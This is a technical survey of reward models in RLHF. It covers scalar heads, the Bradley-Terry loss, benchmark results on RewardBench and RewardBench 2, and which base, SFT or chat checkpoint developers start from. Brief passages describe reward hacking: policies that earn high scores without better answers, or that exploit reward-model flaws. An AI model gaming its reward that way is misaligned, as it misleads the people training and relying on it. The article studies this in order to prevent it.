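# Initializing reward models and preference-model pretraining

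## What is a reward model, and what does it take from the language model it is built on?

A reward model is a language model that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, or score, instead of text. A higher score means people are more likely to prefer that answer. Developers use the scores mostly to train another language model, the policy, which writes the answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits tasks whose goal nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving a clear summary or telling an engaging story.

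RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer process. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, *The RLHF Book*, places it within post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Post-training also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. Checkable problems generally need no learned reward model. For most other tasks, the training signal is still human preference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of judging a story's creativity, pace and plot.

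Developers build a reward model by taking a saved language model, replacing its last layer and training it on human choices. The reward model therefore depends on both those choices and the language model it started from.

### From human comparisons to a trained policy

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) is an early and simple example of these steps. The team wanted a model that could summarize a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They started with a model that could only continue text and fine-tuned it on summaries written by Reddit users to get a first policy. They then showed paid labelers pairs of summaries from this policy and other sources, with one labeler judging which summary in each pair was better. A prompt with two answers and a mark on the better one is called a comparison, and the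 team released 64,832 of them.

Next they trained a reward model to predict the labelers' choices, so they no longer needed a person for every judgment. The policy wrote a summary, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusted the policy's weights to make high-scoring summaries more probable. They repeated this process for a million summaries.

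The score was not the entire reward. For a post $x$ and a summary $y$, the policy received

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ is the policy during training and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the policy as it was at the start. The second term charges the policy for drifting away from its starting point. The team needed it because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the labelers. When they varied the strength $\beta$, light optimization produced summaries that people liked more. Heavier optimization produced summaries that people liked less, and eventually the scores and the human preferences ran in opposite directions.

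Within those limits, the method worked well. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the recipe to general requests and produced InstructGPT. Their labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, which give less information than 36 independent ones. When the team shuffled all comparisons into one pool, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they processed all the comparisons from each prompt together. They used about 13,000 prompts with example answers, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

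### Turning a text predictor into a scorer

A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Its output layer converts that list into a probability for each possible next token, often some 50,000 of them. To make a reward model, developers remove the output layer and put in its place a linear layer with one output, the scalar head. The score is then

$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}} + b$$

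where $\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}}$ is the hidden state at the last token of the answer, $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of weights of the same length and $b$ is a constant. The weights in $\mathbf{w}$ start at random values. All the other weights in the network keep the values they already had.

These models work from left to right, so the hidden state at each position reflects only the text up to that position. Only the last token's hidden state can therefore reflect the whole answer. The standard recipe discards the outputs at every earlier position, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026).

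Few of the reward model's weights are new. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model of Stiennon and colleagues, the hidden state has 4,096 entries, so the head adds roughly 4,100 weights, fewer than one in a million. The head's starting values still had some effect on the result, as did the order of the data, so the team trained three to ten copies with different random seeds and kept the best.

Training usually adjusts the language model's original weights along with the newly added ones. *CRISP* (2026), a paper on cultural propriety, does this with Qwen3 models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. *OR Else* (2026) instead freezes a Llama 3.2 model of 1 billion parameters and uses 8,000 comparisons to train only a small head on top of it, with about a million weights. The comparisons can therefore change how the head turns the model's representations of language into a score, but not the representations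 themselves.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Labelers supply choices, while a reward model has to supply scores. A statistical model of paired contests that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links the two. If the answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

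Training lowers the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice. With $r_c$ for the chosen answer and $r_r$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

Suppose a reward model gives one answer a score of 2.0 and another 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that a person prefers the first answer. The loss is about 0.20 if the labeler chose the first answer and about 1.70 if the labeler chose the second. If the scores were equal, the loss would be 0.69 either way. The size of the gradient with respect to the score difference is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome (0.18 if the labeler chose the first answer, 0.82 if the labeler chose the second), so confident mistakes produce the largest corrections.

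The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Both OpenAI teams shifted their scores after training so that human-written answers averaged zero.

### Base, SFT and chat checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training, and a reward model can start from any of several checkpoints.

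A base checkpoint has only learned to predict text, so it may respond to a question with something like the rest of a web page. In an example from the RLHF Book, Llama 3.1 405B Base continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, then fragments of a news log and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was post-trained from the same base model, answers in two sentences.

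A supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoint is one stage further on. Developers keep the next-token objective but train on example answers until the model replies to requests. A chat checkpoint has usually gone through preference training or reinforcement learning after SFT. Companies release this version as an assistant, often with "Instruct" in its name. The preference stage is often direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

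These stages are easiest to see when a developer publishes a checkpoint from each one. The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 8B on Meta's base model Llama 3.1 8B and released the weights after SFT, after DPO and after a final round of reinforcement learning. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) uses this series to compare starting points for reward models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct comes from the same base model but went through different post-training. A model's lineage is the chain of checkpoints it was trained from, and two models share a lineage if they descend from a common checkpoint.

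The labels "base" and "chat" don't specify exactly how a model was trained. Apertus 1.5 8B, one of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), went through reinforcement learning before DPO, the reverse of Tülu's order, and the final versions of both count as chat checkpoints. Base models may also have been trained on instruction data. Bilibili's *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a base model and a control version trained on text with all instruction-related data removed, which implies that the ordinary base model had seen some.

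### Why the starting point matters

Stiennon and colleagues pretrained their models on 200 to 300 billion tokens, then trained the reward model on about 65,000 comparisons. Each comparison contributes one binary label, which carries at most one bit, so all the labels together carry at most about 8 kilobytes of information.

The imbalance has grown since. The Index team pretrained a model of only 1.9 billion parameters on 2.8 trillion tokens. Human comparisons have not kept pace, because careful ones are expensive. HelpSteer2-Preference contains 9,125 comparisons, and its successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, contains 40,476, for which Wang and colleagues drew on more than 6,400 annotators. An older, less carefully made set from Anthropic has about 160,000. Adding comparisons also improves accuracy slowly. In the summarization experiments, doubling their number raised the reward model's accuracy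 by about 1.1 percentage points.

A few tens of thousands of choices can teach a network that people dislike bugs and false statements, but they are too few to teach it what a bug in C++ looks like or who was president in 2006. The network must already be able to recognize such errors. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a blog post about a 7-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model), proposes that the model mostly reuses concepts from pretraining. Its author calls this an unsubstantiated hypothesis, but the post's experiments fit it. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into recognizable features, revealed features for web addresses that lowered the score and features for "Thank you" and "No problem" that raised it.

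A commenter then searched the training comparisons for web addresses. In 940 comparisons, an address appeared only in the rejected answer, and in 199, only in the preferred one. The reward model had presumably learned what a web address is during pretraining, and then learned from the comparisons to penalize it. The penalty is crude, and a stronger starting model might have learned a subtler rule from the same data.

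Ahrabian and colleagues tested more directly how much a reward model depends on its starting model, using the same comparisons with 40 different chat models as starting points. The best alternative of similar size beat the usual choice, a Llama 3 model, by 3% to 14% on a standard benchmark. This dependence is also a limitation, because human comparisons rarely supply what the starting checkpoint lacks. A policy may therefore encode facts that its reward model does not. Preference-model pretraining adds a stage of training on large sets of easily collected comparisons, to try to get more out of the scarce human ones.

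### How researchers measure reward models

The most obvious test of a reward model is how often it agrees with people on comparisons outside its training data. The highest achievable score is low because people disagree with one another. Labelers in both OpenAI projects agreed only about 73% of the time. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, put the limit on such test sets at 60% to 70%. They built the RewardBench benchmark from pairs in which one answer is verifiably better, for example because the other contains a bug or a wrong fact.

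RewardBench has 2,985 items in four categories: ordinary chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning in mathematics and code. Each item is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer. The reward model scores the two separately and gets the item right if the chosen answer scores higher, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. By 2025 the best models exceeded 95%, and Wang and colleagues judged the benchmark no longer useful for telling them apart. They also objected to giveaways in the data, such as boxes around the correct mathematical answers but not the wrong ones.

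*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished queries from real users. In five of its six sets (factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety and focus), the reward model must give its highest score to the one right answer among four, so random guessing would get 25%. The sixth set, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A model earns credit on this set for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the right answers' scores closer to each other than to those of the wrong answers. The final score is the unweighted average across the six sets.

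Scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, partly because the correct answer must beat three wrong answers instead of one. A scorer that wins 90% of pairings would rank the correct answer first between 73% and 90% of the time against three wrong answers of the same difficulty. The lower figure is $0.9^3$, which applies if the three pairings are independent.

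Accuracy matters because of how people use the scores. The use that takes the least compute is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. The policy's weights don't change. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, choosing among 16 answers per prompt from the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B, and found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the selected answers. The benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well, where the outcome also depended on which checkpoint the reward model started from.

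## Which checkpoints have developers started from, and what reasons did they give?

Since 2020, developers have started reward models from base, SFT and chat checkpoints, and some have added another training stage before training on human comparisons. Most name the checkpoint in a single sentence, few explain why they chose it, and even fewer report trying an alternative.

### The first recipes, 2020 to 2023

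For OpenAI's summarization work, Stiennon and colleagues started both the policy and the reward model from the SFT models that had written the first summaries. They didn't explain why they started the reward model there. Perhaps little explanation was needed, since the SFT checkpoint had to exist before anyone could collect comparisons.

Ouyang and colleagues started InstructGPT's final reward model from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on nine public language datasets, including BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and RACE (school reading tests), according to the paper's appendix. The main text instead describes a reward model that starts from the SFT model. They wrote that they used the fine-tuned GPT-3 "mostly for historical reasons" and found similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model.

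This finding is useful but thinly supported, because the team gave no figures and "similar" could refer to accuracy on new comparisons or to the quality of the trained policies. The order of training may partly explain the history. The team picked its final SFT checkpoint by reward model score, so it needed a reward model before it could pick that checkpoint.

Anthropic started from plain language models and added preference-model pretraining (PMP), a stage of training on comparisons that were cheap to collect. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced PMP and provided evidence for it by comparing models fine-tuned with and without it on varying amounts of data. In 2022 Anthropic used the same method to build seven reward models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, for training its assistant. The policies started instead from a language model that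 Anthropic had trained to behave as if a prompt full of exemplary conversations always preceded the user's message.

Alibaba adopted PMP a year later. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes a reward model that starts from a pretrained Qwen model, goes through PMP and then trains on higher-quality human comparisons. The team called this order "crucial". It reported accuracy before and after the last step, but not for a reward model that skipped PMP, so the figures don't show whether PMP was needed.

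Meta gave the most explicit reason of the period. In 2023, it started the Llama 2 reward models from chat checkpoints so that they would have the same knowledge as the policy and would not favor made-up facts. Meta reported no experiment to support this argument. It described the starting points only as "pretrained chat model checkpoints", so it is unclear whether the weights came from the SFT stage or a later one.

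### Base or chat: the recipes of 2024 and 2025

A year later, Meta started the reward model from the pretrained checkpoint instead, as described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and did not comment on the change. The order of training may partly explain the choice. Meta trained the reward model first, then had its latest chat model write 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring answer as SFT data. That round's SFT checkpoint therefore didn't exist when the reward model was trained, although from the second round on, Meta did have the previous round's chat model.

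NVIDIA switched from base models to an instruction-tuned model. The reward model in *HelpSteer* (2023) started from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), NVIDIA used two base models, Llama 3 70B and its own Nemotron-4 340B. These reward models have a head with five outputs, one each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The larger one scored 92.0% on RewardBench, and in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) NVIDIA credited the result partly to the strength of the base model. Four months later, every reward model trained for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

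A reward model trained from the Llama 3 70B base model scored 88.8% on RewardBench, and the best comparable one trained from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 92.7%. The gain can't be attributed to the chat checkpoint alone, because the Llama version also changed and the newer reward model predicted only helpfulness instead of all five attributes.

Teams that publish a reward model for general use, rather than to train a particular policy, can start from any released model. Skywork started from chat models. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes its starting points, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 27B, simply as "existing aligned models". For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the team used three Llama Instruct models and four Qwen3 models. It stopped at 8 billion parameters, citing training cost and ease of deployment, but did not explain why it chose Instruct versions.

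This second project did compare model families. The team trained all its main reward models on the same 26 million comparisons. The one that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, and the one from Qwen3 8B averaged 79.3. This suggests that the starting model still matters even with that much data, although the team might have narrowed the gap by tuning the training for each family.

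Developers still sometimes start from base checkpoints. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) starts from a pretrained InternLM2.5 model and adds one pass of its own reward-model pretraining method, POLAR.

### Reasoning models as reward models

A generative reward model keeps the output layer that a scalar reward model discards. It reads the prompt and the answers, writes an assessment, and ends with scores or a ranking, so the starting checkpoint must already be able to write and reason.

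According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained its reward model from SFT checkpoints, but it did not explain why it chose them. The preference data included the reasoning behind each reward. DeepSeek said this helped to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without giving better answers. For open-ended questions, DeepSeek also used DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, without training it further for this purpose. On RewardBench, single judgments were correct 87.0% of the time, and majority votes over six judgments were correct 89.6% of the time.

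Wang and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a reasoning model. They used reinforcement learning to train a generative reward model to predict preference rankings and helpfulness scores. In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a team at the online retailer Shopee chose an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek, citing its "strong chain-of-thought reasoning". The team trained it on a fixed set of preferences and then froze it. Where a reference answer existed, the policy earned a reward of 1 if the frozen model judged the policy's answer at least as good as the reference, and 0 otherwise.

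NVIDIA's newest recipes start from Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to turn it into a generative reward model. The team said it chose the generative format because earlier work had found that such reward models generalize better than Bradley-Terry ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) starts from the same checkpoint, and its reward model compares every pair of answers that the policy generates for a prompt.

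The table lists most of these recipes in chronological order. A dash in the last column means that the developer described the starting checkpoint without giving a reason for choosing it.

| Developer and source | Year | Starting checkpoint | Stage before the final preference training | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | SFT | None | — |
| OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Base (GPT-3) | Fine-tuning on nine public language datasets | History; other starts gave similar results |
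| Anthropic | 2022 | Base | PMP | To get more from human comparisons |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 2023 | Chat | None | Same knowledge as the policy |
| Alibaba, *Qwen Technical Report* | 2023 | Base | PMP | Pretraining before fine-tuning is "crucial" |
| NVIDIA, *HelpSteer* | 2023 | Base (Llama 2) | None | — |
| NVIDIA, *HelpSteer2* | 2024 | Base (Llama 3, Nemotron-4) | None | — |
| Meta, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 2024 | Base | None | — |
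| NVIDIA, *HelpSteer2-Preference* | 2024 | Chat (Llama 3.1) | Training on helpfulness ratings, for the best model | The two kinds of data complement each other |
| Skywork, *Skywork-Reward* | 2024 | Chat (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2) | None | — |
| DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 2024 | SFT | None | — |
| Skywork, *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 2025 | Llama Instruct and Qwen3 models | None | Cost and deployment (for size only) |
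| POLAR | 2025 | Base (InternLM2.5) | POLAR pretraining | — |
| Shopee, *Each Prompt Matters* | 2025 | Reasoning model (Qwen3 8B) | None | Strong step-by-step reasoning |
| NVIDIA, *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 2025 | Reasoning model (Qwen3 235B) | None | Generative models generalize better (for format only) |
| NVIDIA, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | 2026 | Reasoning model (Qwen3 235B) | None | — |

The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic stop in 2022, so the later rows describe only other developers and don't show what those two companies do now.

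### Practical reasons for each start

Many of the choices in the table depend on which model existed when a team first needed a score. Labelers need answers to compare, and a base checkpoint often fails to answer, so the first comparisons usually come from an SFT checkpoint, as most of InstructGPT's did. That checkpoint is already available when the labels arrive, and it has the added advantage of having produced much of the text the reward model will score. A base checkpoint is the obvious choice when the reward model has to come first, as it did for Nemotron-4 340B Instruct, because NVIDIA used the finished reward model to help train it. Outside teams can download a chat checkpoint.

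The conversation format is another plausible reason for starting from a chat checkpoint. Chat models receive their input with special tokens that mark who wrote each message and where it ends. Meta designed a new set for Llama 3. A chat checkpoint has already learned what these tokens mean, while a base checkpoint may have to learn it from the comparisons. The tokens matter to a reward model because the head often reads the hidden state at one of them, which in the *HelpSteer2* models is the token that ends the response. Anthropic's 2021 team found that adding an end-of-context token to every sequence visibly improved its reward models, with or without PMP. In the paper version of his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert describes the formatting choices made during SFT as a common language for the later stages.

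Still, no developer in the table cites the format as its reason, and it can't be much of an obstacle. NVIDIA trained its two *HelpSteer2* reward models from base checkpoints on only about 10,000 examples, and the larger one took first place on RewardBench. Malik and colleagues later found that every post-trained checkpoint they tried was a better starting point than Llama 3.1 8B Base. Familiarity with the format may account for some of the difference, but their experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

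An older reason comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO needs a second scoring network, the value function, which estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. Both OpenAI teams initialized it from the trained reward model, so the reward model also had to be a good starting point for the value function. Ouyang and colleagues considered their 175-billion-parameter reward models less suitable for this because their training could be unstable. DeepSeek-V3 and Nemotron 3 Nano instead used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average. GRPO needs no value function, so developers are freer to choose a reward model that differs from the policy.

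### What later rounds start from

RLHF often runs in rounds. As the policy improves, its answers become harder to tell apart and less like those in the reward model's training data. In 2022, Anthropic found that its final reward model agreed with people on 74% of comparisons between answers from its earliest assistant, 70% where best-of-N sampling had selected the answers, and 67% where the answers came from policies trained with reinforcement learning. So developers collect new comparisons and train another reward model, which can start from the original checkpoint, the previous reward model or the newer policy.

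Starting over with all the data is the best-documented choice. Stiennon and colleagues retrained on all their labels whenever a new batch arrived. Anthropic mixed new comparisons with old ones and trained new reward models at each iteration, updating its deployed models roughly weekly for about five weeks. Meta ran six rounds for Llama 3, each time training the reward model on all available preference data, while the policy's DPO stage used mainly the latest batches.

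None of these teams explained why it didn't continue from the previous reward model, but overfitting is a likely reason. Ouyang and colleagues found that training for several passes over the same comparisons quickly made their reward model worse on new ones, and Meta limited Llama 2's reward models to a single pass for the same reason. Continuing from an old reward model on the combined data would mean a second pass over the old comparisons. Continuing on the new data alone would avoid that, but the model might lose some of what it had learned. Starting over takes one pass over all the comparisons, which requires little compute compared with pretraining.

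*HelpSteer2-Preference* comes closest to testing whether it helps to continue from an earlier reward model, although it involved two kinds of label rather than two rounds. The team first trained a reward model to predict helpfulness ratings, then used it as the starting checkpoint for a Bradley-Terry model. That model scored 93.7% on RewardBench, compared with 93.0% for a Bradley-Terry model trained without the first step. The team attributed the gain to complementary information in the ratings and the preferences. RewardBench is small enough that each score has a sampling error of about half a percentage point, so the gain could be partly luck.

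Starting from the newer policy would give the reward model whatever the policy learned in the last round. Meta may have done this for Llama 2, since it trained five successive chat versions and started its reward models from chat checkpoints, but it did not specify which version supplied the weights. Starting this way might also pass flaws from one reward model to the next, if the policy has learned to exploit them. No developer in the table has published a test of that or a comparison of the three ways to begin a new round.

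## Does a base, supervised fine-tuned or chat checkpoint make the better reward model?

A reward model usually does better on benchmarks if it starts from an SFT or chat checkpoint rather than the base model underneath. Two 2025 studies found this on the same series of checkpoints, but their results differ for the stages after SFT. In one study, the later checkpoints were worse starting points than the SFT checkpoint, while in the other the average score hardly changed.

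### Llama 3.1 8B with about 10,000 examples

Ahrabian and colleagues initialized reward models from six versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One was the base model. Three were Tülu 3 checkpoints, taken after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The other two were Meta's Instruct model and Hermes 3, which Nous Research trained with SFT and DPO.

All six reward models learned to predict HelpSteer2's five human ratings of each answer, so the loss was squared error instead of the Bradley-Terry loss. The team tried ten learning rates for each starting checkpoint. It then scored RewardBench answers with the weighted sum of the five predictions that agreed best with human preferences on held-out comparisons.

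| Starting checkpoint | Safety | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 64.7 | 53.7 | 79.1 | 93.9 | 72.9 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 84.9 | 70.8 | 85.8 | 95.3 | 84.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 82.3 | 69.1 | 80.1 | 94.7 | 81.6 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 83.5 | 65.6 | 78.5 | 93.3 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 84.6 | 68.2 | 84.7 | 95.3 | 83.2 |
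| Hermes 3 | 83.8 | 71.3 | 74.0 | 95.5 | 81.1 |

Reward models initialized from post-trained checkpoints all scored higher than the one initialized from the base model, by 7.3 to 11.3 points. Safety and Chat Hard, the category with trick questions, account for more than four-fifths of the gain from starting with the SFT checkpoint. Chat scores barely changed, since the reward model initialized from the base model already got 94% of those items right. On Reasoning, the reward models initialized from Hermes 3 and the final Tülu checkpoint did worse than the one initialized from the base model.

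The average fell by 2.6 points from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint, and by another 1.4 after reinforcement learning. Chance in the choice of test items would move each average by about 0.7 points. That probably doesn't explain the full 4-point drop, but it could explain the 1-point gap between Tülu SFT and Llama Instruct.

### The same checkpoints with 350,000 comparisons

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss while developing RewardBench 2. To compare checkpoints from different training stages, they combined 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o from the Tülu 3 project with 80,000 that Skywork had selected from existing datasets. They varied the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, and reported the best run for each starting checkpoint. They also tested the base and Instruct versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B.

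| Starting checkpoint | Factuality | Instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 72.0 | 36.2 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 54.1 | 64.9 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 73.3 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 75.2 | 38.8 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 76.4 | 40.0 | 61.7 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
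| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (base) | 69.9 | 36.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 44.4 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 87.6 | 73.3 |

In each family, the base model was again the worst starting checkpoint overall, though not on every test set. The reward model trained from Tülu SFT did worse on math than the one trained from the base model, and the one trained from Qwen Instruct did worse on safety than the one trained from Qwen base.

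Part of the Instruct models' advantage comes from Ties, which has only 102 questions and partly measures how evenly a reward model scores several correct answers. Without Ties, Llama Instruct's lead over its base model falls from 7.9 points to 5.1, and Qwen Instruct's from 5.1 to 2.7. A developer who only needs a reward model to rank a correct answer above incorrect ones can therefore expect a smaller benefit from starting with an Instruct model than the averages suggest.

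Without Ties, the small improvement after Tülu's SFT stage also disappears. The other five sets average 69.7 after SFT, 69.7 after DPO and 69.9 after reinforcement learning.

### Do the stages after SFT help or hurt?

Both teams used the same Tülu checkpoints, so their disagreement has to come from the test, the data, the tuning or luck.

The choice of benchmark explains a good part of this disagreement. Malik and colleagues also tested some of their reward models on the original RewardBench, which Ahrabian and colleagues used. One model that started from Tülu SFT scored 85.9, while two that started from the final Tülu checkpoint scored 83.7 and 81.6. The SFT checkpoint therefore did better on this benchmark even though all three models were trained on the full 350,000 comparisons, about 35 times as much data as Ahrabian and colleagues used. On RewardBench 2, the better of the two models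 from the final checkpoint narrowly beat the SFT-based model, 68.7 to 67.9. The runs differed in learning rate and number of passes over the data, so the starting checkpoint may not account for all of these gaps.

RewardBench 2 also covers skills that RewardBench lacks. Its Safety and Focus sets are successors to RewardBench's Safety and Chat Hard, and the final Tülu checkpoint was a worse start than the SFT checkpoint on all four. It was a better start for factuality, precise instructions and ties. These three sets make up half of the RewardBench 2 average and have no direct counterpart in RewardBench, so gains on them can offset losses that would show in RewardBench scores. This pattern is fragile, however, because the Safety score rose slightly after SFT when Malik and colleagues trained on only the Tülu comparisons or only the Skywork ones.

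Something similar may have happened with reasoning. Ahrabian and colleagues were surprised that reasoning scores fell after Tülu's last stage, which is meant to improve mathematics. They pointed out that 69% of RewardBench's reasoning items test code and only 31% test math. On RewardBench 2, which has a math set but no coding set, the math score was higher after DPO and reinforcement learning than after SFT. The largest gain was nine more correct answers out of 183, so this is weak evidence that the later stages improved math but weakened coding.

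A drop on RewardBench may also matter less than it seems. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared 31 leading open reward models and found that a rise on RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently raise scores on newer benchmarks. The drop here, from 84.2 after SFT to 80.2 after the last stage, is much smaller than that rise.

The amount of preference data is a less convincing explanation. If more comparisons wiped out SFT's lead, the lead should shrink steadily as the data grows. Malik and colleagues trained on each source separately as well as on both:

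| Training comparisons | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Llama Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 80,000 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 65.2 | 70.5 |
| Tülu, 270,000 | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.5 | 69.4 |
| Both, 350,000 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 72.8 |

SFT's lead over DPO grew from 0.7 points with 80,000 comparisons to 1.5 with 270,000, then disappeared when the team combined the sources. The lead therefore didn't shrink steadily as the data grew, but the effect of quantity can't be isolated because the sources also differ in content.

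Tuning and luck could account for most of the small differences in this table. The team did most of its early tuning on the SFT checkpoint, and the best of many runs tends to beat the best of a few. Reward models trained from the SFT checkpoint on the Tülu comparisons scored between 49.8 and 63.5 across nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes. A reward model trained from the final Tülu checkpoint scored 64.8 after one pass over the combined data and 68.7 after two.

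In two pairs of runs with the same listed settings, one from Tülu SFT and one from Llama Instruct, the scores within each pair differed by 0.9 and 1.0 points respectively, presumably because of different random seeds. A half-point difference between SFT and the later stages is therefore no evidence that later training helps, and SFT's leads of 0.7 to 1.5 points with a single source are only weak evidence that it hurts. The 4-point drop that Ahrabian and colleagues found is larger than this variation, but they reported only one score per starting checkpoint, and scores may vary more from run to run when the training set is small.

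Overlap between the training stages could also matter. The DPO checkpoint had already been trained on the Tülu comparisons, so reward models that started from it or from the final checkpoint trained on the same comparisons again. Any advantage from this should have been clearest when they trained on the Tülu comparisons alone, but there they scored 1.0 to 1.5 points below those that started from the SFT checkpoint. Repeating the data may have done some harm, for example through overfitting, but the gap is small enough that the extra tuning of the SFT start could explain it.

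These results don't show that a chat checkpoint is a worse starting point than an SFT checkpoint. Llama Instruct had also been through preference training, and it was the best Llama starting point in every row of the table above. In the same team's runs on the original RewardBench, it also beat Tülu SFT by about 3 points, although Ahrabian and colleagues found it 1 point behind.

The training loss may have contributed to this second disagreement. When Ahrabian and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry loss, Llama Instruct scored 68.7, Tülu SFT 62.1, the DPO checkpoint 58.6 and the final checkpoint 58.8. They did not report a score for the base checkpoint with this loss. With the same loss, Llama Instruct scored higher than Tülu SFT in both studies.

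Those Bradley-Terry scores deserve little weight by themselves. Each model made a single pass over about 9,000 comparisons in batches of 64, or only about 140 updates, and the team reported much more overfitting and instability than with the ratings. The older Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 84.3 with ratings but 60.9 with comparisons. The best reason to take the drop from Tülu SFT to the later Tülu stages seriously is that it appeared under both losses. But all those checkpoints come from one developer's series, and Meta's different post-training produced a chat model that was at least as good a starting point as Tülu SFT in most of these tests.

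### Why might instruction tuning help a scorer?

The simplest explanation is that SFT shows a model many examples of what a reward model has to recognize. Ahrabian and colleagues attributed the gains in Safety and Chat Hard to this kind of exposure. One item in RewardBench 2 asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct choice is a refusal. On the web, a request like this is at least as likely to be followed by instructions as by a refusal, so pretraining does little to teach a base model that refusing is a good answer. A model trained on refusals may already represent the difference between refusing and complying, so a few thousand ratings would only have to teach it which one people prefer.

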